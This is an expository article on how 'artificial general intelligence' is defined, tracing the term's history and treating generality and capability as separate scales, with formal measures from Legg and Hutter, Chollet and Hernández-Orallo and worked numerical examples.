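# Generality and capability as separate scales in the definition of artificial general intelligence

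## How the term AGI came to mean two things

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can mean an artificial system with broad abilities, as opposed to one that does a single job. Most people who use the term now mean a system that meets a more demanding standard and can do nearly everything a person can do, at least as well as a person does it. The term has both meanings because it combines two properties. *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, from narrow to general. *Capability*, also called the level of intelligence, is the difficulty of the tasks it can manage, from low to high.

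A chess computer and a cat show how much the two meanings can differ. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later chess programs can beat anyone alive, but Deep Blue could not have played draughts. A cat can stalk prey, climb, find its way home, learn the sound of a tin opening and tolerate a neighbouring cat, though catching mice is the only thing it does that an employer would pay for. If AGI means "not narrow", the cat is closer, and fails to qualify only because it isn't artificial. If AGI means "as good as a person at nearly everything", neither is close, and it is hard to say which falls shorter.

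Setting the two properties against each other gives four combinations:

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A simple chess program that loses to most club players | Deep Blue |
| **General** | A cat (disputed) | An adult human |

Researchers disagree about which cell a cat belongs in because they differ on how much of its behaviour is instinct and how much variety amounts to generality. Machines can fit in some of the same cells. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) as general but barely articulate. Musser treats level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality.

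Several terms that people often use loosely have fairly definite places on this grid. *Narrow AI* covers the whole top row, which contains systems that work in one domain or a few, regardless of how well they perform there. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives the software in self-driving cars as an example, since its intelligence is limited to its domain. *AGI* in the older sense covers any artificial system in the bottom row. In the sense more common today, it covers only the right-hand part of that row, from the human level upwards. *Human-level AI* matches people across the tasks people do, so a claim to have built it is about both generality and capability.

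*Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all domains. The idea is older than the word AGI. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) discusses a 1964 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's definition requires generality as well as capability, so a machine that outdid everyone at chess alone would not have been ultraintelligent. The US government recently gave the word an unrelated meaning. A September 2026 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of every kind, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). This usage includes even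 spam filters. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### Gubrud's use of the phrase in 1997

The earliest use of the term "artificial general intelligence" that later AGI researchers have found is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He prepared it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, where, according to the abstract, he was to present it as a poster. Gubrud argues that self-replicating factories, or any military production that ran without people, would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because whichever side started building first could gain a decisive lead within days.

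Gubrud (1997) discusses AI as a way to remove people from that production. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or modeled on the brain. Gubrud's examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle.

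So the first known definition already contains both properties. The general knowledge and the long list of jobs give it breadth, and it also sets a human bar. The paper's argument requires that bar because a war machine can dispense with people only if their replacements are about as good as they are. Gubrud put the word "advanced" in front of the term, which leaves room for an AGI that is not advanced, though his argument didn't need one. He also doubted that the human level would be a natural stopping place. He expected AI systems to develop through unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence. He thought that even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably outperform people, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

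### A title for a book

Hardly anyone noticed, and the people who made the term common arrived at it separately a few years later, while looking for a book title. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (Goertzel, 2011) is a first-hand account. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a collection with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". He thought this title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

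Goertzel told the story again in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), and explained that the old title was wrong because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". He felt that the new one lacked the pizazz of a phrase like "Artificial Life", but it was the best anyone had offered. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a second-hand account, dates the start of the discussion to 2001 and adds other participants, including the AI researchers Pei Wang and Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became known for warning about the dangers of AI. Another candidate, "synthetic intelligence", pleased nobody. According to the same account, Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the term in 1997, and Legg remembers the group's reaction as, roughly, "who are you?"

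Goertzel's two accounts agree on who proposed the name but not on every date. In the 2011 post, Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but the book itself is dated 2007. Goertzel also writes in the post about meeting Gubrud at the second AGI conference in 2010, but says in the interview that they met at the 2009 conference in Washington. The year 2009 fits the other dates better, since a first workshop was held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and the annual conferences began in Memphis in 2008.

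The group wanted a name that drew a contrast. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel had two objections to that term. Philosophers used it in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. And calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting to their builders, given that Deep Blue "is a rather strong chess player". This second objection depends on separating generality from capability. Deep Blue's limitation was its range, which the words "strong" and "weak" could not express.

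The word "general" distinguished the new research from other AI work and also implied criticism of that work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction by people who thought that projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it in the same article as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing serious work from those wasting their time on games. She adds that some of the supposedly wasted work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

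### Early definitions

The definition in the 2007 book fits that purpose. As quoted in the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, it loosely defines AGI as systems with some self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. The definition doesn't mention human beings. "Complex" implies some capability, but the definition sets no minimum level and mainly emphasizes variety and learning.

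At about the same time, Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in general, not AGI. Their definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", also includes no human standard. They left out self-understanding too, because they thought a machine might succeed without human mental processes.

Wang went further in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, explaining that he and some others took up "AGI" to mean what they thought "AI" should have meant all along. For Wang, intelligence is the general ability to learn, and he calls the particular abilities that learning produces "skill" or "expertise". People tend to have both, but a machine such as Deep Blue can have great skill in one domain and almost no ability to learn. Since the test is whether a system can adapt to something new, the concept applies to animals, and would apply to aliens, without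 comparison with human performance. A cat that learns from experience has some intelligence in this sense, even if the skills it gains are modest.

A different tradition did use people as the measure. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson spoke of human-level AI, and Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures the fraction of ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. When Luke Muehlhauser asked about this older work, Goertzel answered that the AGI organisers had deliberately not built on it. He thought earlier writers had tended to tie the goal to one favoured way of reaching it, and he wanted a community open to every approach. His reason was unrelated to their use of people as the measure.

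The founders wanted human-level AI as well as breadth from the start, but their definition did not include the human level. Goertzel described the book in 2011 as being about AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond", and he had recruited authors who were working on human-level intelligence. He also knew that breadth and level were separate matters. By 2011 he had published a formal definition of the generality of an intelligence, as distinct from its degree, and he conceded that no real system would ever be completely general.

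### From "not narrow" to "as good as a human"

In the years that followed, people gradually came to define the term by the ambition. It was still slightly disreputable in August 2010, when Demis Hassabis, the other well-known founder of DeepMind, gave a talk in San Francisco. An article on a Society of Petroleum Engineers site describes him stalling mid-sentence before he could bring himself to say "AGI". The article defines AGI as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks "as well as, or better than, a human". It puts this comparison with humans first, though it still contrasts AGI with programs that only recognise photos or translate.

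The human standard is attractive partly because it can be measured, at least in principle. Nilsson's fraction of jobs is a number, whereas "a variety of contexts" leaves open how much variety is enough. Legg later moved towards the human benchmark himself. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, he argued in a 2023 interview that any measure of a task's complexity needs a reference machine, and that the human being is the most natural one. Commercial interest also favoured the human standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which excludes a cat as well as any machine that could learn a thousand things and do each of them at the level of a small child.

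The human standard for AGI varies between definitions. Over time, the required capability rose, while the required generality fell in one respect. Nilsson wanted machines to do people's jobs acceptably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his surveys of AI experts, asked about machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human, and OpenAI's charter requires them to do better than humans. The range of tasks also changed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Mitchell recounts that when robots kept failing at simple physical jobs, the common definitions dropped physical tasks, and "general" narrowed to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

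For a long time, nobody had to choose between the two senses of AGI. The choice matters only for an artificial system that is general but well below human level, and no such system existed. Deep Blue, photo recognisers and translation programs do not qualify as AGI in either sense. Animals might have been a test case, but they are not artificial. Humans were the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and because they have both breadth and a high level of ability, it was easy to assume that a machine with one would also have the other.

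Large language models were arguably the first systems to be general without being highly capable. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had already arrived, arguing that existing models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This is a claim about generality, so mediocre answers do not refute it. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. The announcement sounded absurd to them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed "the AGI era" in September 2026 without saying which sense he meant. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he specified no definition and no test.

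## What "general" and "intelligent" each mean

Calling a system general can mean that it already does many kinds of task, that it can learn many kinds of task, or that it can succeed in every environment a computer could simulate. The difference between the first two rarely matters for people, because they do many things and had to learn almost all of them. But a machine may do something only because its builders programmed the method into it, so a list of what it can do is poor evidence of what it could learn.

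### Doing many tasks and learning many tasks

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts definitions of AI from two of the field's founders. In 1968 Minsky described AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. McCarthy, in a later writer's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A thousand programs, each hand-written for a different task, could fully meet Minsky's description without meeting McCarthy's at all.

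Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thinks people confuse skill at a task with the ability to learn because of how humans acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn that they could have applied to something else. This inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have done the learning. It can fail even for a program that does learn. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores the situations it has met and responds to a new one by copying the response from the most similar stored case. With unlimited practice data, the table could master any video game, but it would still be useless outside that data.

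*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of AI, illustrates the contrast with an everyday example. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, and she would come first in a test of only those routes. But Beth can drive anywhere in town, avoid the rush-hour traffic and perhaps even design a street layout for another town. The supplement recommends judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

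The example doesn't quite fit the advice. Once Beth has studied the map, she can reach a new address without learning anything more, and her advantage over Alice is that her knowledge covers more. A system can learn to do many tasks by memorising many separate cases, as Alice would if she kept adding routes, or by learning something that carries over to new cases. A long list of completed tasks doesn't show which of these the system did.

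"Doing" a task is ambiguous too. The essay *Horizontal vs vertical generality* distinguishes contributing to many tasks (horizontal generality) from completing a task with little outside help (vertical generality). A calculator contributes to building a skyscraper and to developing a new AI system but completes neither. A cat contributes to neither, but it does everything a cat needs to do, from catching mice to raising kittens. The calculator is therefore more general than the cat if we count the tasks each contributes to, but less general if we count the tasks each completes. Someone who claims that an AI model can "do" most office jobs could mean either that it contributes to them or that it completes them.

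### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and language models

Deep Blue is narrow on every reading, since it could neither play nor learn any game but chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that programs like Deep Blue judge a position by features that human experts chose and search ahead with many techniques specific to chess. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

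The AlphaGo family of programs is harder to classify. DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, and Silver and colleagues turned a successor, AlphaGo Zero, into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network that plays at random. It plays against itself, searching ahead before each move, and training adjusts the network to match the search's preferred moves more closely and predict results more accurately. Using the same learning algorithm and network design, and almost the same settings, for each game, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two, and an earlier version of AlphaGo in eight. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

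But the team trained a separate copy for each game. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and the designers had to handcraft the network's input and output layers for each game. The chess network is therefore as narrow as Deep Blue, although the method that produced it can learn at least three games. DeepMind later widened the method. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) presents MuZero, a program based on AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game works. MuZero kept AlphaZero's superhuman play at board games and set a new standard on Atari video games.

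"AlphaZero" can refer to a learning procedure or to the network it produces. Chollet calls the procedure an *intelligent system* and the network a *skill program*, which is a frozen copy of what the system could do at one task. Only the procedure could count as general if generality means the ability to learn.

A large language model can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a contract with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which gives it a breadth of performance that no single AlphaZero network has. Its breadth as a learner depends on when the learning happens. During training, developers can teach it a very wide variety of tasks. Once it is running, its weights normally stay fixed. It can still pick up a new task from instructions or examples in the text it is processing, but it loses what it picked up when that text is gone, unless someone saves the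 text and supplies it again.

Some researchers therefore separate *training-time generality*, the range of tasks a system can learn in training, from *run-time generality*, the range it can learn while in use. If a company invents a new filing procedure after a model's training has ended, the model can follow it only if it can learn at run time. Animals have no such division, since they learn and act with the same brain at the same time. Chollet's 2019 distinction between a skill program and an intelligent system doesn't fit language models neatly, because a trained model is a frozen skill program but also acquires skills from examples, as an intelligent system does.

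| | Does many kinds of task | Can learn many kinds of task | Succeeds in every computable environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero's trained chess network | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero's learning algorithm | None before training | Several board games | No |
| A large language model | Yes | Very many in training, some while running | No |

### Why no program is universal

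The last column would also contain "No" for any other computer program. Legg proves this for the simple case of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Given any program that predicts the next digit from the digits so far, we can construct a sequence in which every digit, starting with the first, is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program then gets every digit wrong. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program and flipping its predictions, so a universal predictor would have to be able to learn it.

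The proof holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit that the predictor rates less likely. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. A predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence can be defined mathematically, by combining the forecasts of all computable predictors and giving more weight to those that have done well, but no computer can run it.

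Legg also shows that no short program can be a very general predictor. Some very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences, but a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument between two AI researchers. LeCun dismissed the concept of general intelligence on the grounds that human intelligence is itself specialised, and Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal". Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said a general system has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

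Legg proved that no fixed learning program can learn everything computable, even with unlimited resources. Every computable task does have a program that performs it, and a general-purpose machine with enough memory could run that program if it had it. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory added would meet this standard, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. A learner has to find the right program from experience, rather than just run a program it is given.

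Chollet uses "universality" for the ability to handle any task that one could practically tackle in our universe, and doesn't consider it a reasonable goal for AI. He uses "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks within the range of human experience. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree. *If Anyone Builds It* also treats it that way, and adds that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

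### The child and the PhD holder

The main argument for treating generality and capability as separate concepts is based on a comparison between a child and a person with a PhD. The PhD holder is more capable, because they can solve much harder problems, but doesn't seem to be more general. Both have the same kind of mind, with the breadth of a human mind. If capability can rise this much while generality stays the same, they must be different properties.

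One objection is that the PhD holder has also learned to work in more domains. A chemist can analyse a water sample, drive a car, fill in a tax return and perhaps read German, and a five-year-old can do none of these. If generality is the range of tasks a person can already do, the chemist is far more general than the child and the argument fails.

The argument works if generality means the range of tasks a person can *learn*. The child could learn chemistry, driving, tax law and German. The chemist's studies turned some of this potential into skill but did not create it. Defining generality as universality would not help the argument, because the child and the chemist both lack universality.

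Even in the learning sense, the argument depends on how much time the learner has. Legg and Hutter consider whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that people answer differently because they have different time scales in mind. An adult copes better with most problems immediately, but Legg and Hutter attribute this to experience more than to intelligence. Given a very long time, a system might also succeed without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions. They therefore take intelligence to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. The chemist can learn more kinds of things in an afternoon than the child can, including anything that requires algebra, and the child needs about twenty years to catch up.

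A doctoral student is a better example than a child growing up, because a child's brain also develops over those years, and one could object that the adult is a different system and not the same one with more training. A student's brain changes relatively little between the first and last day of a doctorate, but the graduate can solve problems in one field that they could not solve before. There is no reason to think that the range of subjects this person could learn has grown.

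Counting domains is a more serious problem. A pupil who moves on from arithmetic to calculus becomes more general if calculus is its own domain, but only more capable if both belong to the domain of mathematics. The argument about the PhD holder shows that generality and capability differ once we have a list of domains that doesn't depend on difficulty. It doesn't provide that list, which any attempt to measure the two separately would need.

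Some writers on AI alignment use the same distinction to advise against treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. Human ability comes partly from specialised skills that evolution supplied, such as walking, throwing and outwitting one another. A machine might be able to learn broadly but lack these skills, and so be general but weaker overall than a person. Its weaknesses could be ones no human has, so it needn't resemble a child or a disabled adult. These writers give this advice because humans are our only example, and we can't tell from one example whether breadth and human-level performance must go together in very different minds. That is a good reason to keep the assumption out of a definition, but it isn't evidence that a weak general machine would be easy to make or would stay weak for long.

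### How one score can hide the difference

Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence combines breadth and success in a single number, which they call *universal intelligence*. They start with an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Since the environment determines what earns a reward, almost any task fits this scheme, from guessing coin tosses to winning at chess. The agent's universal intelligence is

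$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
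- *V*, with π and μ attached, is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer.
- 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted results for all the environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total.

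The sum needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make it infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests often rely on this principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

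Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere would have the same total, 1/2, as a generalist that gets 4/7 of the reward in all three.

| | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Generalist | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1/2 |

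The generalist earns 4/7 of the combined weight of 7/8, so its total is also 1/2. The score therefore can't distinguish an agent that is perfect at a single task and hopeless at everything else from one that is mediocre at everything.

The full formula penalises a specialist such as Deep Blue. Chess takes more bits to describe than many trivial games, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue would earn little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learner that records which actions brought a reward, usually repeats the best one and acts at random a tenth of the time. Universal intelligence therefore depends heavily on breadth, but it also depends on how well the agent does in each environment, and the final number doesn't separate the two.

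The weights also don't measure difficulty, because Legg and Hutter chose to base them on complexity. They describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity would give it a tiny weight, even though no task could be easier. A high total therefore doesn't directly measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage.

The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights can change the ranking. Reversing them in the toy case, so that the simplest environment has a weight of 1/8 and the most complex 1/2, lowers the specialist's score to 1/8 and leaves the generalist's at 1/2. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference computer could also change the order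 of two agents, though they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent ones. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so their formula gives a definition of intelligence but no test that anyone could carry out exactly.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure and about the range of tasks. He thinks that a measure of intelligence needs a definite scope, and that for now the only meaningful scope is the tasks humans deal with. Within it, he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Leaving aside some weights and averages, a system's score on one task is

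$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are the relevant information a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution, from 0 to 1, that the system could not get from its initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. If one needs 0.6 units of experience and the other needs 1.8, their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the system that needed less experience counts as more intelligent.

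Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can use either to "buy" skill. The builders of Deep Blue relied on priors, in the form of built-in chess knowledge. OpenAI relied on experience, training its program Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. Five beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

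Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same credit for success whether it comes from built-in knowledge or from learning, and they say explicitly that they don't care how an agent works inside. Learning still affects the score, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and may miss rewards while it finds out. But an agent with suitable strategies already built in would get full credit for them, whereas Chollet would discount them.

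"Intelligence" in Chollet's sense is therefore different from capability. The difficulty of the problems a system can solve belongs to what he calls skill, which he attributes to the finished program and not to the process that made it. Intelligence as he defines it is closer to generality in the learning sense. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes that, under his definition, a more intelligent system is also more generally intelligent, because a better learner can acquire a wider range of skills. If that were right, the definition would not allow for two separate scales.

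The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, though it is plausible for learners with limited time, since a faster learner will get through more subjects. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, and in such a comparison a higher score means faster learning over the same range of tasks. A program could learn any board game within minutes and be unable to learn anything else. Chollet lists the breadth of a system's scope and its efficiency within that scope as separate aspects of general intelligence.

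His definition also leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence". One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive notion reduces entirely to it. An elderly mathematician may learn slowly and still solve problems that none of her younger colleagues can. Most people would call her highly intelligent because the problems she solves are so difficult.

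## Measuring generality and capability separately

Measuring generality seems to require a list of domains, but no list is universally accepted. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) try to do without one in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They sort tasks by difficulty and look at where an agent's successes fall on that scale. By their definition, an agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some difficulty, however low, and its capability depends on how far up the scale its successes go. They express both as formulas and apply them to people, apes, monkeys, rats and several kinds of computer program.

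### Why even scores are a poor measure

A simpler approach would be to test an agent in several domains and calculate the *variance* of its scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. An agent with a low variance does about equally well in all of the domains, which sounds like generality.

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains why the variance of an agent's scores doesn't work as a measure of generality. Suppose one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tests and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent has the same pattern of strengths, but its variance is four times as large because its scores are twice as high. Adjusting for the mean fixes this case, but not tests that allow negative scores. If every answer is either right or wrong, the variance depends only on the share of right answers. Any agent that gets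 70% right has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, whether its mistakes are scattered across the test or all concern one subject.

Grouping the answers by test reveals differences between agents, but the result depends on the grouping. In an example from the 2021 paper, two imaginary agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly, across six tests of four questions. The first agent gets at least one question right in every test, and its test scores have a variance of 0.016. The second gets every question wrong in two tests, which raises its variance to 0.203, so the first agent looks more general. But if we sort the same questions into four subject areas, the first agent fails every question in one of them. The second agent does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, as we would expect of a general agent with limited ability.

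### From a curve to two numbers

To avoid these problems, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with an *agent characteristic curve*, a plot of an agent's success rate against task difficulty. We give the agent tasks of known difficulty, calculate its success rate ψ(*h*), from 0 to 1, at each difficulty *h*, and plot the results with difficulty increasing to the right. The curve usually falls towards the right, but it doesn't have to.

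Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Capability has the same unit as difficulty, so an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 7 and nothing harder has a capability of 7. Unlike an average score, capability counts every stretch of the difficulty scale equally. If the examiner adds a hundred easy questions, a weak agent's average goes up, but its capability stays the same as long as its success rate at each difficulty doesn't change.

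For a smooth curve, generality could be the steepness of the drop. Real curves tend to zigzag, so the paper instead measures how far an agent's successes lie from the easy end. This calculation uses the *first moment* of the curve, which multiplies each success by its difficulty:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing *M* by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the agent solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, this average is half of Ψ. In that case *M* is Ψ²/2, and 2*M* − Ψ² is 0. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, which makes *M* larger. The *spread* is the square root of this excess, and generality is one divided by the spread:

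$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

*I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report with the proofs, shows that the spread equals the standard deviation of a normal distribution if the success rate falls in that distribution's S-shape, well away from the left edge of the scale. A small spread then means that the agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing within a short stretch of the scale.

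### Four agents on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose that difficulties run from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder, so its capability is 3 and its spread is 0. Agent B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. B's capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5, its first moment is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, and its spread is √(2 × 25 − 5²) = 5. B is therefore more capable than A but less general, because its spread is larger.

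| Agent | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to 3, none above | 3 | 0 | Unlimited | +1 |
| B | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | None up to 7, all above | 3 | 6.5 | 0.15 | −1 |
| D | A share that falls steadily from all at 0 to none at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |

A and C have the same capability and opposite generality. B and D also have the same capability, but D is more general because more of its successes are on easy tasks.

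The last column is useful because an unlimited value would spoil any average, and because the raw numbers depend on the unit of difficulty. If the scale runs from 0 to *q*, the squared spread for a given capability is 0 at its smallest, Ψ(*q* − Ψ) for a flat curve, and twice that for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks. The paper places each agent within this range. Its formula simplifies to

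$$r = \frac{S^2}{\Psi\,(q-\Psi)} - 1$$

followed by a square root and a change of sign. As printed, the root fails for every agent more general than a flat curve, because *r* is then negative. The stated range from −1 to +1 comes out if we ignore the sign of *r* when taking the root and restore it afterwards. For agent D, *r* is −0.67, so its normalised generality is +0.82.

Capability can grow while generality stays the same. If A learns to solve everything up to difficulty 8, its curve moves 5 units to the right, its capability rises to 8 and its spread is still 0. Fully general agents are easy to predict. If one solves a task, it can solve every easier one, and the more capable of two such agents can do everything the other can. B is much harder to predict, because we can't infer anything from its success at difficulty 9 about how it will do at difficulty 2.

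B's curve could be flat because B has mastered half of all domains and knows nothing about the others, or because it tosses a coin for every answer. The 2018 report separates these cases by counting a task as solved only if the agent is expected to succeed often enough, for example 70% of the time. The coin-tosser's capability then drops to 0, while the specialist's stays at 5. The 2021 formulas use plain success rates and give both agents the same score, so low measured generality can mean either specialisation or unreliability.

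### Mazes and letter series

The first experiment used Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes, in which a person traces a route through a lattice and tries to collect as many yellow dots as possible. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people and calculated each maze's difficulty from features such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The average normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% of the participants scored below 0, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.03, so the researchers could infer almost nothing about a person's generality from their capability at mazes.

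The researchers suggest that the people who scored below 0 used strategies that suited some mazes and not others, such as heading for the nearest dots or staying in the middle. They may be right, but with only 23 mazes per person, a few careless mistakes on easy ones would have the same effect. Such errors also pull a correlation towards 0, so the true correlation could be stronger than 0.03.

The mazes also show how this measure differs from the *g factor*, a statistical factor that explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Adding many copies of an unusual program to a population can change its g factor, but it doesn't change any other agent's curve as long as the difficulties come from the tasks themselves. In the maze data, no single factor explained more than 12.3%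 of the variation between people, yet some individuals' curves showed high generality.

The second experiment used letter series, in which people had to find the next letter or a missing one. Difficulty was measured by Levin's *Kt*, which doesn't depend on how people perform. *Kt* is the smallest possible sum of the length of a program that produces the solution and the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes. The 48 people who took the test had an average normalised generality of 0.45, so a purely computational measure predicted fairly well what people would find hard. More capable people tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

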